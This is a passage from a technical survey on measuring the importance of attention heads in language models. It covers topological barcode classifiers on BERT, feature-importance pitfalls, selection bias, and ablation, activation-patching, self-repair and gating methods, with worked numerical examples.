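A set of heads can matter to a topological classifier in two senses. It is sufficient if a classifier trained on the barcodes of those heads alone does about as well as one trained on all the heads. It is necessary if a classifier trained on the remaining heads does clearly worse. With S for the set, H for all heads, Perf for the performance of a newly trained classifier and ε for a small tolerance,

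$$\text{sufficient: } \mathrm{Perf}(S) \ge \mathrm{Perf}(H) - \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{necessary: } \mathrm{Perf}(H \setminus S) < \mathrm{Perf}(H) - \varepsilon$$

The word "important" suggests that the top-ranked heads are both sufficient and necessary. Perez and Reinauer tested both properties with the same ranking and found that the heads were sufficient but not necessary.

### Keeping the top heads and removing them

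Perez and Reinauer fine-tuned BERT on four tasks: judging grammaticality (CoLA), classifying the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB), classifying the sentiment of review excerpts (SST2), and detecting spam in text messages. They ran the fine-tuned models on each text and computed barcodes for all 144 heads. They converted the barcodes into persistence images so that they could use an ordinary image classifier. Each bar is plotted as a point by its birth and death, each point is blurred, and the image records how much blur falls into each cell of a 50-by-5 grid. Every head has one image for components and one for loops, so a convolutional network receives a stack of 288 images per text. On CoLA, this network reached 81.2% accuracy, compared with 80.6% for the fine-tuned BERT.

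They scored heads by the classifier's gradients. If ℓ is the classifier's logit and P_h is the set of 500 pixels in the two images of head h, the score is

$$s(h) = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{sentences}}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{p\,\in\,P_h}\ \left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p}\right|$$

A high score means small changes to the head's images would change the classifier's output a lot. Most of the top heads were in BERT's later layers. The ranking barely changed with the number of sentences used to compute it or the rule for merging the two attention weights of a token pair.

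Perez and Reinauer then trained new classifiers, some on only the top n heads and others on all the heads except those.

| n | Accuracy with only the top n heads | Accuracy without the top n heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 81.0% |
| 2 | 82.1% | 80.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 80.4% |
| 10 | 81.0% | 80.9% |
| 30 | 82.4% | 80.4% |
| 50 | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| 70 | 81.3% | 30.9% |

About 69% of the test sentences are grammatical, so always answering "grammatical" would score about 69%. A single head therefore provides most of the improvement over that baseline. The small differences in the middle column mean little, because with 1,043 test sentences, an accuracy near 81% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. The classifier using two heads beats the one using all 144 by nine sentences.

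Removing the top ten heads cost three sentences. Perez and Reinauer conclude that the high-scoring heads are not necessary for the classifier.

They report no results for ten randomly chosen heads. Since the classifier does as well with the 134 lower-ranked heads as with the top ten, it might do almost as well with ten random ones. The CoLA results show that the top ten contain enough information for the classifier, but not how much the ranking contributes to its performance.

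### What happened when the top 70 were gone?

The drop to 30.9% suggests that the classifier needs the top half of the ranking after all. Perez and Reinauer repeated the experiment with other merging rules and with BERT fine-tuned for more epochs (passes through the training data). In every row of the table, they removed the same heads, chosen from the ranking for the first row.

| BERT fine-tuning and merging rule | All heads | Without top 10 | Without top 50 | Without top 70 |
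|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 epochs, larger weight | 81.2% | 80.9% | 79.4% | 30.9% |
| 4 epochs, smaller weight | 81.5% | 81.3% | 80.1% | 81.2% |
| 4 epochs, mean weight | 81.2% | 76.6% | – | 30.9% |
| 10 epochs, larger weight | 83.0% | 82.7% | 82.2% | 81.9% |
| 20 epochs, larger weight | 83.3% | 83.0% | 83.4% | 30.9% |

(The missing entry is a misprint in the paper, which pairs an accuracy of 15.9% with a strongly positive correlation.)

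The 30.9% accuracy equals the share of ungrammatical sentences in the test set, and the Matthews correlation is zero in all three cases. These classifiers labeled every sentence ungrammatical. A classifier that had only lost the information it needed should have given the more common answer, "grammatical", every time and scored 69%, so training probably failed.

The other rows support this. With the smaller-weight rule, the classifier reached 81.2% using the same BERT, sentences and 74 remaining heads as in the first row. The attention patterns of those heads therefore still allow a good prediction, although one merging rule might preserve more of the relevant structure than another. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, accuracy was 83.4% without the top 50 heads and 30.9% without the top 70, a much steeper fall than one would expect from a gradual loss of information. Training with the mean rule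 also seems to have been unstable, since accuracy fell to 76.6% without the top ten heads but was 79.6% without the top 30.

Retraining from several random starting points or fitting a simpler classifier to the same images would settle the question. Until someone does one of these, the 30.9% is poor evidence that the classifier needs the top 70 heads.

### Two heads with the same feature

Correlated features are enough to explain how a classifier can respond strongly to heads it does not need. Cherniavskii and colleagues note that topological features can correlate strongly with one another.

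In the extreme case, two heads produce exactly the same feature x, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the quantity to predict is y = x. A linear model given both copies, x₁ and x₂, predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which is perfect whenever the weights sum to 1. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, known as regularization. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, it is 0.5 for two weights of ½ and 1 for weights of 1 and 0, so the model splits the weight equally. (A small penalty also shrinks both weights slightly, which the example ignores.) Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove that every strictly convex penalty gives identical features equal weights, while the lasso, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, allows any split between the two.

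Either copy is sufficient, and neither is necessary. The usual measures of importance nevertheless give different answers:

| Measure | Only one copy exists | Two copies, weights ½ and ½ | Two copies, weights 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient: change in the prediction per unit of the feature | 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 and 0 |
| Permutation: rise in squared error after shuffling the feature across examples | 2 | ½ and ½ | 2 and 0 |
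| Drop and retrain: rise in squared error when a new model has to do without the feature | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Feature alone: fall in squared error when a new model has only this feature | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley: average fall in squared error when the feature joins, over all orders | 1 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

Shuffling x₁ replaces it with an unrelated value x′, so the error becomes ½(x − x′) and the permutation score, which is the average squared error, is ½. With a single copy, the error is x − x′ and the score is 2. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) proves that permutation importance in a linear model is proportional to the squared weight, so halving the weight reduces the importance to a quarter.

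The Shapley values in the table divide up the reduction in error, whereas those of Cherniavskii and colleagues divide up the classifier's output on one sentence. The copy that joins first reduces the error by 1 and the other by 0, so each averages ½. This version of Shapley values is the SAGE method of Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. They point out that SAGE can give credit to a feature that the model does not use at all, as happens in the last column. *Feature Importance* (2023) concludes that Shapley values take far more computation than dropping features and add little. For duplicated heads, though, the two methods measure different things, since only the Shapley values show that the copies contain useful information.

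Duplication can also change the order of a ranking. If y = x + 0.7z, where z is an unrelated feature with variance 1, the model gives each of the two copies of x a weight of ½ and gives z a weight of 0.7. Gradients, permutation, and drop-and-retrain all rank z first, although x accounts for about twice as much of the variation in y. Testing each feature alone ranks the copies of x first. With ten copies of x, each would have a weight of 0.1, and a gradient ranking would place all ten far below z.

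One remedy is to score correlated features as a group. In the example, dropping both copies of x raises the error by 1, while dropping z raises it by 0.49. *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction* (2025) clusters correlated variables into a tree and tests its branches. The same approach could work for heads with similar barcodes.

Permutation has a further problem in flexible models such as neural networks. Shuffling one of two correlated features creates combinations that never occur in the data, so the score depends on how the model extrapolates. Hooker and Mentch simulated data with ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked those two above three others that had the same effect on the outcome. The problem would be particularly severe with barcodes. Every head processes the same number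 of tokens in a given sentence, so shuffling one head's barcodes could combine 46 component bars from that head with ten from each of the other 143.

Features can also be useful only in combination. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, give the example of two independent coin flips and a label that is 1 when exactly one of them lands heads. Testing each flip alone would give both a score of zero, but dropping either one would make the label unpredictable, because it depends on both.

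Ewald and colleagues distinguish between whether a feature is associated with the label on its own and whether it adds anything once the others are known, and they stress that no single score can measure both. In one of their simulations, they computed the outcome from two features, X₄ and X₅, where X₄ was a noisy copy of a third feature, X₃. Testing each feature alone flagged all three, including X₃, which is not in the formula for the outcome. Dropping features one at a time flagged X₅ but missed X₄, which is in the formula.

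Perez and Reinauer's results fit the case of duplicated features. Their top heads have large gradients, a few of them are enough, and removing them changes little because other heads provide similar information. Their score also has a weakness that duplication does not explain. A gradient does not measure how much a pixel varies, so the score can favour a pixel with a smaller effect. For example, a pixel with a gradient of 2 that varies by 0.01 between sentences moves the logit by about 0.02, while one with a gradient of 0.5 that varies by 1 moves it by 0.5.

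### Using one task's ranking on another

A rough version of the missing comparison with other sets of ten heads exists for IMDB. Perez and Reinauer trained some film-review classifiers on heads they had ranked on CoLA and others on heads they had ranked on IMDB itself.

| Heads kept | IMDB accuracy, heads ranked on CoLA | IMDB accuracy, heads ranked on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 88.8% | 89.4% |
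| 70 | 83.0% | 89.0% |
| 10 | 70.7% | 89.0% |
| 1 | 57.4% | 77.2% |

Ten heads are therefore not always enough, and the IMDB ranking selects much more useful ones for this task. However, the classifiers also differ in architecture, which was tuned for CoLA in the middle column and for IMDB in the right column. Architecture makes a difference of only 0.6 points with all 144 heads, so it is unlikely to explain the 18-point gap at ten heads, though it could matter more when the input is small. Testing every combination of ranking and architecture would separate their effects.

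Results on the other tasks are less uniform. On SST2, ten heads ranked on CoLA reached 88.3%, almost as much as ten ranked on SST2 (88.9%). With five heads, the figures were 72.4% and 89.5%. For spam, ten heads were enough with either ranking. Perez and Reinauer's conclusion that high-scoring heads are not shared across tasks therefore rests mainly on IMDB and on very small sets of heads.

A predictive ranking of heads should change whenever the label does, because different features are associated with different labels. A ranking that changes with the task therefore doesn't show that each task relies on different heads. Perez and Reinauer also fine-tuned a separate BERT for each task, so a head in the same position may have different attention patterns in the CoLA and IMDB models.

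### Choosing the best of 144 heads

Even without correlated features, a ranking based on few labelled examples is unreliable. Suppose that none of BERT's 144 heads is related to the label, so each has a 50% chance of classifying a pair of sentences correctly. On 100 pairs, the accuracy of one head has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the heads' results are independent, the best of the 144 will score about 63% on average. With 20 pairs it will score about 79%, and with 1,000 pairs about 54%. In a model with 1,024 heads, the size that Bazarova and colleagues used for hallucination detection, the best head would score about 66% on 100 pairs. Real heads are correlated, which makes the effect smaller.

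This is selection bias. The winner's score is too high because the same examples were used to choose it and to measure it. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, show that a noisy selection criterion can lead to over-fitting even when it is unbiased for each candidate. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of the data and tests on the rest, helps only if features are chosen again inside each round. *A scale space approach for unsupervised feature selection in mass spectra classification* cites an experiment in which choosing features on all the data beforehand produced perfect classification of fake datasets.

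Testing on new data corrects the top-ranked head's score but does not show that it is the best head. If one head has a true accuracy of 75% and another of 73%, and their errors are independent, the worse head will score higher on 100 pairs more than a third of the time. Both would do well on new data, so their order matters little to someone who wants a good detector, but a claim about a particular head depends on which one ranked first.

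Cherniavskii and colleagues examined how the amount of extra labelled data affected their choice of heads for minimal pairs. The groups of heads, their sizes and their average accuracy became more stable with more examples. But a group chosen with only one extra example could score above 80%, so accuracy can be high even when it is quite uncertain which heads belong in the group.

A direct check is to shuffle the labels many times, repeating the whole search each time and recording the best head's score. The best head on the real labels should beat nearly all of these scores. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which recommends shuffled labels among other controls, notes that 20 repetitions are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Without such a correction, about seven of 144 heads with no predictive value would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. The paper shows a similar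 problem in a BERT with random weights, where several components of the internal activations had nominally significant correlations with the sentiment of 300 film reviews.

### BERT's answer and the classifier's answer

Perez and Reinauer call their selection of heads "pruning" and compare it with studies that disabled heads inside BERT. But in their own experiments BERT always runs with all 144 heads, and only the classifier's input shrinks. A late head's attention pattern depends on the residual stream, to which all the heads in earlier layers have added their outputs. A classifier that receives images from two late heads therefore still benefits from most of BERT's computation, and its 82.1% does not show that a BERT with two heads could classify sentences by grammaticality. This pruning mainly saves time on computing barcodes. Computing the images and classifying them takes about twice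 as long as BERT's own prediction with the simplest filtration, and up to 70 times as long with the most elaborate one.

An experiment with adversarial attacks shows that the classifier and BERT can classify the same text differently even when both have learned the same task. Perez and Reinauer used TextAttack, a program that changes words in a text until a model's classification changes. For example, replacing "bleak" in "Unflinchingly bleak and desperate" with "eerie" made BERT classify the excerpt as positive. They collected 89 such changes to SST2 excerpts that BERT had originally classified correctly, and gave the topological classifier the persistence images from before and after each change.

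The topological classifier's answer stayed the same in 46 of the 89 cases. In 40 of these, it remained right while BERT switched to the wrong answer, and in the other six it had been wrong from the start. The attacks altered the barcodes, but often not in a way that changed the classifier's decision. With images from only the top three heads, the answer stayed the same in 52 cases.

Perez and Reinauer conclude that the topological classifier is more robust than BERT. Their comparison favours the classifier, because they kept only attacks that had succeeded against BERT and made none against the classifier itself. Whichever model is more robust, the two disagreed in those 40 cases. The classifier predicted the right answer from the attention patterns BERT produced while reaching the wrong one. The heads that kept the classifier's answer stable may therefore not be the ones that changed BERT's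 answer, and finding the heads that changed it requires intervening on BERT itself.

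## How is a head's causal effect on the model measured?

Researchers measure a head's causal effect by running the model twice on the same input, once normally and once with part of the head's computation overwritten, and comparing the target behaviour in the two runs. They choose what to overwrite, what to replace it with and which behaviour to compare, and each choice can change which heads rank highest.

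The simplest intervention is to set the head's output to zero. Michel, Levy and Neubig did this in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) with a translation model that had 96 heads in its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. When they removed one head at a time, only eight removals changed translation quality significantly, and four of those improved it. In BERT, they could remove about 40% of the heads together without noticeable harm, but performance fell quickly after that. A head that can be removed alone without harm may therefore still belong to a group that the model needs.

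### The replacement value

Let z_h(x) denote the output of head h on input x, and m(x | z_h := v) the target behaviour when v replaces that output. The three standard ablations differ only in their choice of v.

| Ablation | Replacement v | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | How well does the model do if the head adds nothing? |
| Mean | The average of z_h over a reference dataset | How much does the model need the differences in the head's output between inputs? |
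| Resample | z_h(x′) for another input x′, drawn at random | How well does the model do with an output that belongs to a different text? |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads that emerge during reasoning training, splits a head's output into its average and the deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

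Suppose that one number in a head's output is 6 after a plural subject and 4 after a singular one. Zero ablation replaces it with 0, mean ablation with 5, and resample ablation with 4 or 6. Later layers never receive a 0 or a 5 from this head in normal use, so how they respond to either value may reveal little about how the model normally works. Zero ablation is usually more disruptive than mean ablation. If later layers rely on the number being near 5, zeroing the head can severely degrade the model's performance even if they don't use the difference between 4 and 6. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) credits this argument for mean ablation to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found zero ablation too aggressive, because a model pruned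 that way had to keep more of its components to perform well.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three ablations on one scale. They pair each input x with a partner x′ of the opposite class. If a(x) and a(x′) are the normal values on the two inputs and c is their midpoint, a replacement v amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2\,(c - v)}{a(x') - a(x)}$$

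The dose λ is 1 for the normal value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the partner's value. In the example, zeroing the head gives λ = 2(5 − 0)/(4 − 6) = −5 on a plural sentence and +5 on a singular one. If later layers read the number linearly, they receive a "singular" signal at five times its normal strength in both cases. On singular sentences, the ablation therefore strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 here, but on real data it matches the midpoint only on average.

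Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do damage. It deletes information about the input, and it can also "spoof" later layers with information that is wrong or makes no sense beside the rest. Only the first tells us what the head was good for. To reduce the second, they search for the constant that does the least damage:

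$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid z_h := a),\ M(x)\big)\,\big]$$

Here M(x) is the model's normal prediction and 𝓛 measures how far the altered prediction departs from it. A constant contains no information about x, so if another input-independent replacement changes the prediction more than a\* does, the extra change must come from spoofing. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, finds a\* by starting from the mean and improving it by gradient descent.

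Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification (IOI), a common task in this literature. After *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*, GPT-2 small should prefer *Mary* to *John*. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues had traced the heads involved in this task. Li and Janson ranked the model's heads and feedforward blocks under each ablation method and compared the rankings with one from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

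| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.907 |
| Damage under optimal ablation as a share of damage under this method (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 100% |

With a correlation of 0.590, the order of the components can change considerably even when the model, task and components stay the same. About 89% of the damage from zero-ablating the median component is spoofing, by Li and Janson's interpretation.

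The choice between zero and mean ablation matters less for heads on which a task depends heavily. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing the five heads most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, cut the performance of Llama-3.1-8B by about 41%. Mean ablation of those heads cut it by about 36%, while zeroing five random heads cut it by about 6%. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation because mean ablation often barely separated one group of heads from another. The paper treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are switched off completely.

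### Activation patching

Resample ablation inserts an output from an unrelated text, which changes many things at once. Activation patching uses a pair of inputs that differ in one respect. For example, the clean input x is *The keys to the cabinet*, the corrupted input x̃ is *The key to the cabinet*, and m is the logit of *are* minus the logit of *is*. One can copy the head output in either direction:

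$$\text{noising:}\quad m(x) - m\big(x \mid z_h := z_h(\tilde{x})\big)$$

$$\text{denoising:}\quad \frac{m\big(\tilde{x} \mid z_h := z_h(x)\big) - m(\tilde{x})}{m(x) - m(\tilde{x})}$$

If m is 3 on the clean input and −2 on the corrupted one, and copying one head's clean output into the corrupted run raises m to 1, the head restores (1 + 2)/5 = 60% of the difference.

Noising tests whether a head's clean output is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two tests are not symmetric. Suppose two heads both supply the information that the subject is plural, and either one is enough. Noising one head changes nothing because the other still works, while denoising either one restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, noising either one disrupts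 the behaviour, but denoising only one does not restore it. Denoising can also overstate a late head's own contribution, because its clean output already reflects what earlier heads did on the clean input.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) use causal mediation theory to explain why, in general, patching can misstate a head's own effect. A patching effect combines the head's own effect with interaction terms, which measure how much that effect depends on the state of other components. In GPT-2's IOI heads, these terms cause patching to miss some components and overstate the effects of others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also find that obvious remedies, such as changing the estimator or patching larger units, fail in predictable ways.

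Patching can only find heads that respond to the difference between the two inputs. A head that detects the end of a noun phrase would do the same after *key* and *keys*, so patching would miss it. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed this limitation on IOI, where three heads known as name movers copy the right name to the output. When they corrupted the prompt by changing only the second *John*, patching detected at most one of the three. When they changed the two names in the first clause instead, nearly every variant of the method detected all three.

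Zhang and Nanda also compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: swapping names and adding random noise to the vectors of the important words. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After a swap, they showed the same pattern with the two names exchanged. After noise, they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other, as if the model could no longer do the task. Noise also made one early head look harmful, although that head helps on normal prompts. They recommend swaps wherever suitable pairs exist.

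### Replacing only the attention pattern

All the interventions so far overwrite the whole head output, so they cannot separate the attention pattern from the value vectors. One can instead overwrite the pattern A with another pattern A′ and let the head continue with its usual values, which gives an output of A′VW_O. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted inputs, uses uniform attention. In a model that reads from left to right, this means

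$$A'_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1/i & \text{if } j \le i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with tokens numbered from 1. In BERT, every weight would be 1/n. (The paper calls this mean ablation, although it does not average any head outputs.)

Pattern replacement tests whether it matters which tokens the head attends to. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and their value vectors, once projected by W_O, would add 4 and 0 to the target logit difference. The head adds 3.6. Zeroing its output removes all of this, but uniform attention would still add 2.0, so only 1.6 depends on the pattern. If both tokens had values worth 4, the head would add 4 under any pattern, so zero ablation would show a large effect and pattern replacement would show none. Barcodes depend only on the pattern, so pattern replacement is the relevant measure for a claim about a head's topology.

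Uniform attention can be as unnatural as a zero output. Many heads attend mostly to an attention sink, a token (such as the first one) whose value vector adds almost nothing. If such a head puts 0.98 of its weight on a sink with value 0 and 0.02 on a token with value 4, it adds 0.08. Uniform attention would put 0.5 on each token, so the head would add 2.0. The experiment would then show a large effect for a head that was doing almost nothing, because the intervention itself increased the head's output.

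A milder option is to copy the attention pattern from a paired input x̃ and keep the values from the current input x, so that the head outputs A(x̃)V(x)W_O. This tests whether the difference between the two patterns matters, and it requires both inputs to have the same number of tokens.

### Total effect, direct effect and self-repair

Since each head adds its output to the residual stream, one can calculate its own contribution to a logit difference without changing the model. Let u_r and u_w be the columns of the final matrix for the right and wrong answers, and s the factor by which the last normalization step divides the sum. The direct effect of head h at the last token is

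$$\mathrm{DE}_h = \frac{z_h \cdot (u_r - u_w)}{s}$$

Ablation measures a head's total effect, which includes both its direct effect on the model's output and the effect of the resulting changes in later layers. A head can have a large total effect but hardly any direct effect. In IOI, for example, one group of heads works mainly by changing where the name movers attend.

The opposite case causes more trouble. Suppose a logit difference of 3.0 consists of 2.0 from head A, 0.2 from a backup head B, and 0.8 from everything else. When a researcher ablates A, B's contribution rises to 1.7.

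| Intervention | A | B | Rest | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | – |
| Ablate A | 0 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Ablate B | 2.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Ablate A, hold B at its normal output | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Ablate A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Ablating A causes a drop of only 0.5 because of self-repair, although A directly contributed two thirds of the total. A third head with a direct contribution of 0.6 and no backup would rank above A in a study that ablates one head at a time. The drops from ablating A and B separately add up to 0.7, but ablating both together causes a drop of 2.2.

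*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) measures self-repair with a relation from earlier work, in which the change in the logit difference roughly equals the repair minus the direct effect. In the example, the repair is 1.5 and the direct effect is 2.0, so the change is −0.5. The relation works best for late heads. If a head acts mainly through later heads, the repair estimate also includes the head's ordinary influence.

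In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated all three name movers in GPT-2 small. The logit difference between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held those eight heads at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, about half of what the backups had gained, so other components presumably adjusted as well.

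The amount of repair varies. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate, from the study that named this the "Hydra effect", that backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated ten heads that retrieve information from the text and measured 0.97 logits of repair. Backup responses from other components supplied 0.51 of this. The rest came from heads that normally push down whatever the model is about to predict, which push less when the prediction is weaker, and from the last normalization step, which rescales what remains.

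Ahmad and colleagues argue that a component like B need not switch on when another fails. In four language models judging whether statements are true, they varied the strength of an important neuron's signal in steps and measured how much other components contributed. Within the normal range, the contributions followed a straight line, own + γλ, where λ is the signal's strength and own is the contribution when λ is 0. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those sloped downwards, opposing the signal in the unaltered model. If B follows the same line and ablating A takes λ from 1 to 0, then own is 1.7 and γ is −1.5. B's small normal contribution of 0.2 would be the sum of the two. The main experiments cover a single task, but on IOI all seven heads that followed the line also opposed the signal.

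On either account, testing heads one at a time in the intact model underestimates A's effect and reveals little about B's. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in every such test. They therefore measure each head's ablation effect before and after removing a chosen set of heads, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. In the example, B's effect grows from 0.2 to 1.7. On IOI, this ranking picked out the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best ranking based on the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not expose the backups (AUROC about 0.40).

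So the claim has to specify whether the model needs the head or normally uses it. Ablating A alone tests whether the model needs A, and shows that it needs it little. Measuring A's direct effect, or ablating A with B held fixed, is more informative about whether the model normally uses A.

### The choice of metric

Accuracy can stay the same even when ablating a head has a large effect. In the example, ablating A leaves the right answer ahead by 2.5, so accuracy on that input does not change. Now suppose a model answers four questions correctly, with logit differences of 4, 4, 4 and 0.2. Ablating head P lowers the first three by 3 each, for an average drop of 2.25, but every answer stays right. Ablating head Q lowers only the last one, by 0.5. The average drop is 0.125, but accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, so the two measures rank P and Q in opposite orders.

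Measuring the effect by loss, the negative log-probability of the right answer, changes the ranking of heads in a different way. A head that raises the logits of all names equally makes *Mary* more probable after the IOI prompt, so removing it increases the loss but does not change the logit difference between *Mary* and *John*. Zhang and Nanda prefer logit difference on IOI because such a head does not help the model choose between the two names.

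Zhang and Nanda also found a head that was detected with one metric but not with another. Head 11.10 in GPT-2 small makes the right name less likely. They counted a head as detected if its patching effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. With probability as the metric, a head like this one needed an effect below −0.027. But the right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no effect could be lower than −0.03. Head 11.10's effect was −0.022, so it was not detected. It was detected when the same interventions on the same prompts were measured by logit difference, which has no such floor.

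### Gates over all heads at once

A model with 144 heads has more than 10,000 pairs of heads and about 490,000 triples, too many to ablate every combination. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues instead multiplied each head's output by a learned gate and penalized the model for open gates. This closed the gates on 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian translation model and lowered BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. However, the model's weights kept training along with the gates, so the remaining heads could have taken over work from the closed ones. The result therefore shows that ten heads can be enough, but not that the original model used only those ten.

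Retraining can almost entirely hide differences between components. In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) pruned feedforward units from an image classifier by several methods and then fine-tuned it. Every version, including one with randomly chosen units removed, ended within 0.7 percentage points of the original 84.62% accuracy.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made gates more useful for studying the model as it is. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) redefines gates as masks m_i that blend a component's clean output with its output on a corrupted input, m_i · clean + (1 − m_i) · corrupted, so a closed gate passes on misleading but realistic information. GPT-2 still got 95.8% of the answers right on IOI with the gates of 76.4% of its heads closed. On a task about choosing a later year, the method closed the gates of 93.8%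 of heads, leaving nine open.

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, freeze the model's weights and fit only one gate G_h between 0 and 1 for each head. They fit all the gates together so as to make the correct text y as probable as possible. If a head makes no difference to the task, nothing pushes its gate either way, and a gate near 1 would be ambiguous. They therefore add a weak pressure, with a strength and direction set by λ:

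$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G)\ -\ \lambda \sum_{h} \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The function σ⁻¹ is the inverse sigmoid, which increases with the gate. A positive λ pushes gates towards 1 and gives the values G⁺, while a negative λ pushes them towards 0 and gives G⁻. Changing λ moves the gates of heads that matter less than it moves the gates of other heads.

| Class | Score | Example (G⁺, G⁻) | Score in the example | Expected effect of ablation |
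|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | G⁻ | 0.98, 0.95 | 0.95 | Performance falls |
| Interfering | 1 − G⁺ | 0.05, 0.02 | 0.95 | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | G⁺(1 − G⁻) | 0.97, 0.04 | 0.93 | No change |

Nam and colleagues applied this to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When they switched heads off in order of their scores, the probability of the correct text changed as predicted in the table. Heads that earlier studies had identified by activation patching tended to have high facilitation scores. On syntax questions, 25.6% of heads scored at least 0.5 on facilitation and 63.0% scored at least 0.5 on irrelevance. On mathematics, the figures were 52.6% and 39.0%.

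Closing a gate zero-ablates the head, which carries the same risk of producing states that never occur in the model's normal use. A head's class also depends on which other gates are open. If two heads can replace each other, the pressure to close gates will tend to close one of them, and which one may be random, so a head labelled irrelevant in one fit may be labelled facilitating in another. Nam and colleagues repeated each fit with ten random seeds. On syntax in Llama-3.1-8B, 68.5% of heads were facilitating in at least one fit, but only 1.4% were in all ten. On mathematics, 75.0% were facilitating in at least one fit and 25.3% in all ten.

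## Why can a barcode predict a label that its head does not affect?

A topological classifier receives a barcode computed from a head's attention pattern A, while the rest of the language model receives the head's output, A V W_O. Two classes of text can therefore differ in their barcodes but not in the head's output, or the reverse. This follows from the definitions, but finding out how common such mismatches are in trained models requires experiments.

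### Two heads with the same barcodes

Take any head and make a weak copy of it by multiplying its value matrix W_V by a small number ε. The attention pattern depends only on the incoming vectors and on W_Q and W_K, so the copy has the same pattern as the original on every text. Its output is smaller by the factor ε:

$$A_{\text{copy}} = A, \qquad \text{output}_{\text{copy}} = A\,(\varepsilon V)\,W_O = \varepsilon \cdot \text{output}_{\text{original}}$$

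Suppose that in grammatical sentences some token puts 0.9 of its attention on [SEP], the marker at the end of BERT's input, and 0.1 on the verb. In ungrammatical sentences it puts 0.6 on [SEP] and 0.4 on the verb. With an attention weight of 1, the original head's value vector for [SEP] would add 0 to the target logit difference, and its value vector for the verb would add 5. The original head therefore adds 0.5 in grammatical sentences and 2.0 in ungrammatical ones. The copy, whose output is scaled by ε = 0.001, adds 0.0005 and 0.002. A classifier can separate the sentences equally well with either head's barcodes, because both heads have the same attention weights.

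This proves that no score computed from barcodes can determine a head's causal importance. A more detailed topological summary would not help, because the two heads have identical attention patterns.

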